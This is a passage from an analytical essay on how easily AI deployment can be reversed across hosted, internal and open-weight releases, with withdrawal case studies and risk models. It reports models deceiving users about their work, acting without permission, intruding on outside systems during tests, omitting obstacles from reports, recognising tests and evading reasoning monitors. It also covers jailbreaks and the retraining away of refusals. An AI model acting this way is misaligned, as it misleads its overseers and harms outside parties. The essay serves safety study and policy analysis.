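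The government influenced who could use GPT-5.6 before its public release. On June 26, two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have the new models at first. Quartz (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners. A government testing centre examined the models, OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions, and the general release began on July 9.

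OpenAI objected to gated releases becoming the normal procedure, because gating kept the models from defenders and others who needed them. Even so, the public waited 13 days for access, while the shutdown of Fable 5 made that model unavailable for more than 18 days after customers had begun to use it. The gated start also let OpenAI check whether its filters were blocking legitimate work, which is easier to correct with 20 partners than with millions of users. But gating could not rule out a later discovery like Amazon's. Fable 5 had been through government testing too, and people who started looking after launch still found the jailbreak.

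### The withdrawal delay, link by link

The dates show roughly how long each stage of the withdrawal delay took. For Fable 5, "noticing" means finding the jailbreak, since nobody has reported any harm from it.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out | Launch to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, change of instructions | About 3 days | Hours | Hours | About 3 days |
| GPT-4o update, full reversal | About 3 days | About 1 day | About 1 day | About 5 days |
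| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About 2 days | About 1 day | Under 5 hours | Between 3 and 4 days |
| Outsiders using Mythos Preview | At least 2 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Over 2 weeks |

The other cases don't fit these columns. Anthropic carried out SK Telecom's removal almost at once, but it is unclear how long officials took to become concerned and decide. GPT-5.6 needed no withdrawal, and its 13-day wait came before general release. OpenAI promised to reverse the first removal of GPT-4o after about a day, and the second removal followed a 15-day timetable.

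In every case in the table, noticing the problem took longer than any other step, including carrying out the decision. Switching Fable 5 off was quicker than restoring the old GPT-4o because a shutdown doesn't require a working replacement. OpenAI used a quicker, partial remedy to limit the damage while it prepared the full reversal.

If a catastrophe would take a month on average to arrive and withdrawing the model takes four days on average, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 12%. With an average delay of two weeks, the same length as the minimum delay for the outsiders using Mythos Preview, the chance is about 32%. For a catastrophe that would take ten years on average, both chances are below 0.5%.

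These cases probably make hosted models look easier to withdraw than they are, because the table can only include harms that someone has noticed. Anyone who uses the model can see flattery, and Amazon had skilled people looking for jailbreaks in the week of the launch. The group with access to Mythos Preview had reasons to keep quiet, and the public learned of it from a news story. A patient attacker would have stronger reasons to keep quiet.

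## Using a model inside the company

Internal use should be easier to end than any hosted release. The users are employees, one company owns every copy, and no hospital or bank depends on the model, so the company loses little more than research time by switching it off. It also doesn't have to give customers notice or persuade a partner to cooperate.

OpenAI has stopped internal work at short notice more than once. In August 2026 it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had hacking abilities at the level it calls critical. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28 but kept some smaller ones on hold. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports another pause about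 four weeks later, in training the company's most advanced models. None of these pauses took a product away from customers, so they led to no protest like #Keep4o.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

The best evidence that internal use can prevent a mistake comes from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 but dropped the release on September 28, after its researchers raised concerns during testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

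In the terms of the unilateralist's curse, internal tests gave an optimistic developer new evidence that changed its mind before it acted. This is an encouraging contrast with the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched despite its testers' unease. This time the company stopped a launch that was days or weeks away.

Stopping was also fairly easy, because nobody outside the company had come to rely on GPT-6.1 Astra and customers could keep using older models. The timing may have made the decision easier too, since OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives met President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure over misbehaving models. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if the fault were less obvious or a rival were about to launch.

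OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next models, on November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's findings that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may be much milder. OpenAI avoided releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but it may not have fully solved the problem that made that version unsafe.

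Internal use can also continue after a company cancels a release. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of Zeff's article, says that OpenAI would use the same base model for further research. Researchers need something to study to find out why the model deceived people. But the company still holds weights that someone could steal, and employees may still run versions of a model that the company considers unfit for customers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, seemed to accept that internal use carries risks. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe inside the company as well as after a launch.

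### Effects outside the company

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI models under internal evaluation intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, in July 2026, and OpenAI learned of it a week later. OpenAI has since deactivated one of the models involved, which it had never released. This stopped anyone from using that model again but did not undo the intrusion.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which some of its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

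In September Anthropic judged that these incidents showed a narrow kind of misaligned behaviour. The models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never hidden evidence of what they did. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. However, confusion about whether the targets were real doesn't fully explain the behaviour. When Anthropic edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely.

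Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the records of its recent internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking out of one of the company's own sandboxes, which are test environments walled off from other systems, to reach something it was not supposed to. Models exploited several mistakes in how the sandboxes were set up, but they did not compromise any system outside them.

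According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Meta reported similar behaviour in internal tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during security tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The 19 included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. If such code got into a widely installed project, it could keep doing harm long after the testers had switched the model off.

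The known harm from all these incidents is small compared with the harm a public release could cause, but the incidents weaken the assumption that a model's effects stay with its owner. AI agents browse websites and run software as part of their normal work, so much of what they do can affect outside systems. Better barriers will prevent some similar incidents, but they can't take back a message that someone else has already received.

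### Fewer people to notice a mistake

Outsiders usually can't see an internal step, so they can't correct it. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak within two days because they could use the model. No customer or rival could have found a jailbreak in a model that only OpenAI's staff could run.

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident began in May, and OpenAI's own staff missed several chances to catch it. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that the company opened a security incident on July 5 and interrupted the behaviour by chance, but its response team did not understand what it was dealing with. The behaviour had resumed by July 8. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that watching agents' logs closely is a basic part of running them.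 OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and further isolated its test environments.

Outsiders can help a company notice a model's faults sooner. Suppose the company's own monitoring takes 60 days on average to notice a fault, and the fault is equally likely to come to light on any day. If four outside groups were each as quick as the company, and all five worked independently, the first would notice the fault after 12 days on average. Real outsiders would often see less than the company does, and some faults appear only in internal logs. Even so, a company that keeps a model to itself may lose more time noticing a problem than it saves by being able to switch the model off immediately, and the longer delay makes it more likely that a catastrophe happens before the model is switched off.

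New laws could easily miss this problem. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is promoting a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had that ability in the summer of 2026, but they did not get an early enough warning that they needed to use it.

Much of AI safety policy focuses on a model's release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) traces this focus to products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, so testing them before sale makes sense. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that such tests don't adequately manage the risk from AI, because a model can be dangerous before any customer has it. A rule that applies only at release also doesn't cover a model that its owner never releases.

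That possibility is central to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their best models for themselves, because they can automate their own research without outside oversight or competitors watching. Apollo Research expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside companies. It found almost no governance of internal use in 2025, and one of its main worries is that a company could gain a dangerous amount of power before anyone else noticed.

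OpenAI now publishes some information about internal use, in a section of its report on GPT-6.2. According to Mowshowitz, the company had used the models internally with controls similar to those for outside users. But OpenAI published the report when it released the models, after the internal use had begun. A company that uses a model only internally has no launch to prompt such a report.

Secrecy also removes most of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse. Developers can't pool their evidence about a step if they don't know that anyone is considering it, and they can't learn from a rival's mistake unless the rival discloses it. The earlier assumption that developers repeat one another's mistakes and learn nothing from them was pessimistic for public releases but may be close to the truth for internal use, although each mistake will often do less harm.

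Disclosure can change this. Anthropic reported its own incidents about a week after the Hugging Face intrusion became news, and later checked more of its records for similar behaviour. Companies can still disagree after a disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. The two companies had different models and safeguards, so both could have been right. But if Anthropic was too optimistic, OpenAI's pause did nothing to reduce the risk from Anthropic's models.

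Employees can partly make up for the lack of outsiders who could object. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and they had information that no regulator had, but they worked for the company that would have profited from the launch. Confidential reports to a government testing body would give someone with less at stake a chance to object, without showing competitors how the model works.

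### Research that outlasts the model

Switching off a model doesn't undo the work people have done with it. Before its release, GPT-6 Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to MacRumors (2026). If OpenAI had deleted the model the next day, the solutions would have remained. Nobody would want to reverse that benefit, but a company also keeps any methods a model helps it find for building more powerful AI.

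Suppose a model doubles the pace of a company's research, and the company switches it off after three months because it turns out to be unsafe. The company has done six months of work in three, and it keeps the three-month lead. If its discoveries also let it work 50% faster without the model, the lead grows to seven and a half months by the end of the first year. The gain could be good or bad for the world, depending on what the company has learned to build and whether its safety research has kept up.

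When a model does research, the unrecoverable part of the harm grows with every day of use. Withdrawing the model faster therefore reduces that part as well as the harm that would have stopped anyway. This changes the expected-loss formula's result that shortening an already brief delay does little to reduce slow harm, because the formula treats the unrecoverable share as fixed from the start.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to advance AI research. OpenAI used the model internally before release, so any gains to its research began before the public had access. OpenAI's description covers only released models, so an unreleased one may have reached the threshold earlier.

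Apollo Research's other main worry is that a company could lose control of its AI by using a misaligned model to help build the next one. A model that hides its failures could leave errors in code or experimental results that later projects depend on. If such a model leaves 20 serious hidden faults, and a review after its withdrawal has a 90% chance of finding each one, the review will miss two on average and has only a 12% chance of finding all 20. The company could throw away everything the model produced, but after several months that might mean abandoning much of its other research too.

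A company can limit this problem by recording which model did which work and having people or other models check the important parts as the work proceeds. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.1 Astra damaged OpenAI's research, but it gave people unreliable accounts of what it had done, which would make any damage harder to trace.

### Internal testing as a way to find faults

AI companies can reasonably reply to these criticisms that they find faults by using their models internally. If OpenAI had banned all internal use of GPT-6.1 Astra, it could not have discovered the deception before customers did. OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and workplace settings for harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions and data loss. Testing also improves the safeguards. After its summer incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment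 or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person.

The reply is a convincing argument for testing, but it doesn't justify every kind of internal use. Suppose that releasing a harmful model would do 1 unit of harm. Isolated tests would catch 60% of harmful models, and tests with live internet access would catch 80% but could cause some harm themselves. The live tests are better than no testing if they cause less than 0.8 units of harm per harmful model tested, but they are better than isolated tests only if they cause less than 0.2. The second comparison is usually the relevant one, because a company that can run live tests can normally run isolated ones too.

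However, an isolated model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary internal work might therefore reveal faults that an artificial exercise misses. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, so a company can't assume that it will catch every fault in realistic work.

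The safest approach is probably to stage the release inside the company, starting with isolated tests, then giving the model real tasks under close monitoring, and letting it act on outside systems only after the earlier stages have gone well. This would slow research, and a company that thinks internal use is fully reversible has little reason to accept the delay. That belief could also lead it to start using a model on weak evidence, just as an off switch lowered the threshold for launching a hosted model.

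## Releasing a model's weights for download

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because nobody outside the company had a copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer do this once someone outside has downloaded them. Deleting the original file then only stops new downloads from that address, and the developer has none of the controls it keeps over a hosted model.

A licence can forbid some uses, but it is hard to enforce. For example, Meta's open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

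The safeguards inside a published model are also weak, because they consist mostly of training the model to refuse certain requests, and anyone with the weights can train it again. After Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it refused almost no unsafe requests and scored as well as before on a general science test. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again a few times. Users who retrain a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards without noticing.

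Updates don't solve this problem, because they reach only the people who choose to install them. Many honest users prefer a model that nobody can change or retire, and AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights. The people who protested against the loss of GPT-4o could have kept using it if OpenAI had released its weights.

### A recall that failed

Microsoft tried to take back a published model in April 2024. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2 on a Monday and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In an April 16 apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months and had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output, which it was then running.

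404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites. A company could also keep offering the model as a service. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the hosting firm OctoAI says it put the model online almost as soon as it came out, and it still invites readers to try it after Microsoft had withdrawn it.

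Microsoft noticed its mistake, decided to withdraw the model and did so within hours, faster than any of the hosted-model withdrawals described earlier. In the expected-loss formula, a shorter withdrawal delay reduces the loss only if withdrawal ends the harm, which it didn't in this case.

The failed recall probably did little damage, however. No one had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, and Microsoft withdrew it because nobody had run the test. The model was also a retrained version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, which published its own instruction-following version the same week. Even if the recall had worked, anyone could still have downloaded a model of about the same ability.

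### What a release adds to what people already have

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with other models and tools. In the one-shot model, a developer that publishes dangerous weights causes the whole loss L, but if a perfect substitute is already available, the developer causes almost none of that loss.

OpenAI used this reasoning when it decided to publish gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" danger threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology.

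To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and on hacking, using competition puzzles. Testing only the released version would have been misleading, because it scored zero on one biology test simply by refusing to answer.

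In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold. The retrained model was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area.

At least one rival open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, although the retrained gpt-oss was somewhat better. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. This gap probably overstates what the release added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models in the same way.

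This was a much more serious test than checking how often a model refuses. It still depended on OpenAI's own methods, and METR (2025), which reviewed them, did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The result also describes what a skilled attacker could do in 2025, but people will be able to combine the same weights with better tools for as long as copies exist.

Marginal risk has a further weakness when many developers use it, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer publishes only models that score at most 4 points above the best open model. Ten such releases could raise the best open score by up to 40 points, although every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. OpenAI's first question guards against this because the High threshold stays fixed when rivals release models, but asking only the second question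 does not.

The moving baseline also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. If the most optimistic developer publishes a model that all the others would have withheld, the others can then publish similar models and point out that these add little. Zhang notes the more basic difficulty that developers often lack a shared baseline.

### Commey's model of withholding

Marginal-risk tests mainly concern attackers, but if a developer withholds a model, defenders have to find a substitute too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what happens when the two groups find one at different speeds.

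A developer that has built a model useful for both attack and defence can keep it behind controlled access, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, or publish it at once, with safeguards or with hardly any. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, don't depend entirely on this choice. They may steal the weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman or use a rival's release. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer of these options. Opportunistic attackers have almost none, and there are more of them when access is easy.

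Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The rates are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Restricting a model gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. At the paper's discount rate of 35% a year, permanent access from today is worth 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, attackers can expect 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. Publishing the model eliminates this gap because both groups get the full 2.86.

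Defenders gain more than attackers when the weights are published, but attackers also have the capability for 37% longer than they otherwise would. Whether publishing is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attacker can do with the model and how much a defender can prevent. The result about the gap between defenders and attackers doesn't measure either of these, so it can't justify publishing the weights.

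The same point is clearer at a fixed date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is its rate. If the model is worth q to a group that has it, publishing adds

q × e^(−λt)

to that group's expected capability at time t. With the baseline rates and q = 1 for both groups, this gives:

| Time since the decision | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders |
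|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| One year | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Two years | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Three years | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Defenders gain more at every date, and both gains shrink as substitutes spread. But in Commey's own baseline, the AI model is slightly more useful for attack (q = 1.10) than for defense (q = 0.95). With these values, attackers gain more from publication for about the first seven months, and defenders gain more after that. A government worried about the next few months could therefore reach a different conclusion from one planning for two years, even if both accept all of Commey's numbers.

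Other inputs reverse the result. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2, then after a year publishing adds 0.22 for defenders and 0.82 for attackers. Opportunistic attackers, who would almost never find a substitute themselves, gain almost the full value of the model whatever the other two groups do.

Restrictions on models can hinder defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems, it first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to analyse logs full of real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model running on its own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events without sending them to another company. Commey cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this case because nobody tested how much GLM 5.2 contributed compared with other tools.

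### The price of not being able to recall a model

Commey treats ordinary misuse as a recurring annual cost and adds a separate one-time cost, I, for losses that arise specifically because nobody can recall the copies. In the baseline, I is 0 for controlled access, 0.38 for open weights with safeguards and 0.52 for open weights with few restrictions.

The table compares the four policies at the baseline (less negative is better) and shows how often each was best when Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations.

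| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate publication with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The amount of opportunistic misuse also has a large effect. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it is in the highest.

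With everything else at its baseline value, the permanence cost, I, would have to rise from 0.38 to about 0.73 before controlled access beat immediate publication with safeguards, and roughly triple before it beat the plan that gives defenders a head start. The paper does not establish whether 0.38 is too low, and a developer worried about engineered pandemics might reasonably choose a far higher number.

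The head start works only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before publication. In the baseline case, where selected defenders take about five months on average, the best head start is 1.72 years and has a 72% chance of success. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of success, and extending it indefinitely would not improve that chance.

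Removable safeguards are worth having in Commey's model. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove them freely, but that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and slow legitimate defenders by 13%. These assumptions account for much of the difference between the last two rows of the table.

The model leaves out the developer's ability, under controlled access, to withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful or cancel a planned publication. It assumes that the developer commits to a policy at the start and never learns anything that would change its mind. In the earlier worked example, the ability to withdraw raised the value of acting immediately from 1 to 5.8. Commey's ranking includes that advantage only if I happens to be large enough to cover it. Adding learning to the model would probably strengthen the case for controlled access and the head start.

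Commey also considers a state that already has an equally good model. Withholding the weights would not stop that state, so the choice depends on whether publication's benefits outweigh its other downsides. On the baseline figures, publishing with safeguards is better than controlled access if it lets defenders prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year. This threshold is low compared with controlled access's total baseline cost of 1.459, partly because I is only 0.38.

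### How far behind open models are

The best available evidence on substitutes compares open models with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The lag was six to ten months in its tests of models released between January and September 2025.

The newer range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it ran only a few such simulations.

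The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the network test cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which performed less well. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and so may not need the better model. These are advertised prices, however, and leave out the cost of people and targets.

Later estimates are similar. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The lag seems to be shorter for general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a little over four months. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

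An average lag can hide a large gap in a particular skill. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, an earlier Kimi model, four days before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten tries, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in about half the cases.

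### How much sooner a release makes a capability available

If open models reliably reach a closed model's level within four to seven months, a developer that releases a model's weights makes its capabilities openly available at most that much sooner. The effect is smaller for a developer that is already behind. If its model matches the closed models of three months ago, and another open model would have reached that level in one to four more months, the release makes those capabilities openly available only one to four months sooner.

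This can make a permanent step much less harmful than the one-shot model implies. Suppose the harm builds up steadily, with the discount rate of 10% used earlier, and someone else will certainly publish an equivalent model. Most of the harm would then have happened anyway, and bringing it forward by four to seven months adds a loss of only 3% to 6% of L. With five developers and V* = −1, the expected loss from a permanent step falls from 0.58 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

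The same point holds in Commey's terms. Suppose the baseline rates cover only private routes to a substitute, and a rival releases an equivalent open model after six months on average. The rival's release adds 2 a year to both groups' rates. After one year, publishing then adds 0.05 for attackers and 0.07 for defenders, instead of 0.39 and 0.50. The benefit to defenders shrinks along with the harm, so a developer can't cite the rival's expected release to dismiss the danger and still claim the full benefit.

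The argument is much weaker for a developer at the frontier, because a past lag shows only how quickly others built and published earlier models. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Rivals might take longer than usual to reproduce a large jump, or might reproduce it and decide it is too dangerous to publish. If there is a 10% chance that nobody else would ever publish an equivalent, the expected loss from releasing six months early rises from 5% of L to 14%.

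A frontier release would also change the lag, because rivals could build on the published weights and would probably finish their next models sooner. The release would then bring forward a series of capabilities, and the developer could not stop that by withholding its own next model.

Some harms depend heavily on when the capability arrives. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. A release six months early would expose four times as many flaws as a release on schedule. If harm is proportional to the number of flaws, the early release accounts for three quarters of the total harm, compared with only 5% for the same six months when harm is steady.

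Another danger of the argument that someone else will publish anyway is that it can cause the release it predicts. This happens when several developers believe it about each other, and each would have held back if it had expected the others to do the same. A trailing developer can check the claim against models that people can already download, while a frontier developer can only forecast what others will release.

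### Hosts, chips and the law

The largest published models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Most people who want to use a model of that size need a company to host it, and governments can put pressure on those companies or restrict their supply of chips.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they apply at the right points. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend tracking advanced chips and building location features into them to keep terrorists and small hostile states from obtaining enough of them.

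These measures would be most useful against people who have the weights but lack the hardware. They would be less useful against the well-resourced attackers whom Tse and colleagues expect to cause most misuse of the largest open models, since those attackers may own suitable chips. They would do nothing about small models. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek published six smaller versions of R1 on the same day as the full model.

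In January 2025 the US government introduced export controls on certain closed weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public, so a developer could in principle take its model outside the rule by publishing it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the wider rule containing these controls. Commey adds that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained, and that China's rules for AI services give it no power over copies abroad.

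Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. This could end access to a hosted model across the EU, but if the weights had been published, the provider could do little more than Microsoft did with WizardLM-2. The prospect of a fine may still give developers a reason to be careful before publication. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice puts more weight on safeguards and documentation before release, since developers can't easily monitor open models afterward.

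Some American politicians and officials have considered acting against open models. Lawfare reported in September 2026 that companies hosting Chinese models faced the threat of legal liability, and that Scott Bessent had said sanctions were possible. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September 2026.

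A national ban would reduce the number of developers able to publish (N in the original formula), but not to zero. If ten developers could take the V* = −1 step and a ban stopped five of them, the chance that someone takes it would fall from 82% to 58%. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a ban would be a mistake because most of the capable open models are Chinese and people would keep downloading them. Hedlin wants the US government to promise large payments to American companies that build open models that meet set performance and safety standards.

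That plan could draw users away from less careful developers. It would also pay more companies to take permanent steps, which raises N, so the plan's value depends heavily on whether the safety standard catches mistakes an optimistic developer would miss.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If a developer can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model after publishing its weights, it can try to prevent the model from acquiring the most dangerous knowledge during training. Unlike with a recall, the developer can test whether this worked while it still has the only copy.

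OpenAI tried a limited version of this with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material on biological and other weapons before training and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They gave both models the same training to remove refusals and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two did about equally well.

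Wallace and colleagues find it encouraging that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the biology data, since halving it made so little difference. But that small difference also means that the cuts didn't make gpt-oss noticeably safer. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of more thorough removal, since a model can learn a great deal from half of a large dataset.

Even after a developer has thoroughly removed knowledge from a model, a model that reasons well could look up some of the missing facts online. OpenAI's retrained model could use a web browser, and the company had already found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests. Removal should therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to find or to put into words, such as the practical skill of getting a difficult experiment to work.

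Removing hacking skills from a model without making it less useful is probably harder than removing dangerous knowledge of biology. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still sell a good programming assistant, but a model that can find and repair software flaws has most of the skill it needs to exploit them. Removing that skill would also remove much of what defenders want from the model.

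## How a retractable step becomes permanent through theft, leaks and imitation

A developer that never publishes its model's weights can still lose control of the model. A thief may copy the weights, someone authorized to hold them may leak them, or a rival may train a new model to imitate the old one. The developer chooses none of these, and it can't reverse them by switching off its own copy. Internal use and hosted access therefore stay retractable only while nobody else has a copy or a good enough imitation.

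### A chance that accumulates

Suppose a retractable step turns into a permanent one at a constant rate of m per year. The chance that this has happened within T years is

1 − e^(−mT)

T here is a length of time, not the earlier action threshold. With m = 0.2, an average wait of five years, the chance is 18% after one year, 33% after two and 63% after five.

The unrecoverable share of a mistake's harm grows accordingly. If 20% is unrecoverable on the first day, the developer can prevent the other 80% only if no copy has escaped before it acts. The unrecoverable share then averages 35% after one year, 46% after two and 71% after five, not counting the harm the model does in the meantime.

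If an escaped copy does as much harm per year as the original, the fraction r/(r + d) in the expected-loss formula becomes (r + m)/(r + m + d). With five developers, V* = −1, k = 0.2 and m = 0.2, the expected loss rises from 0.148 to 0.156 if withdrawal takes one month on average, and from 0.187 to 0.251 if it takes one year. The increase is smaller when withdrawal is faster because there is less time for anyone to take a copy.

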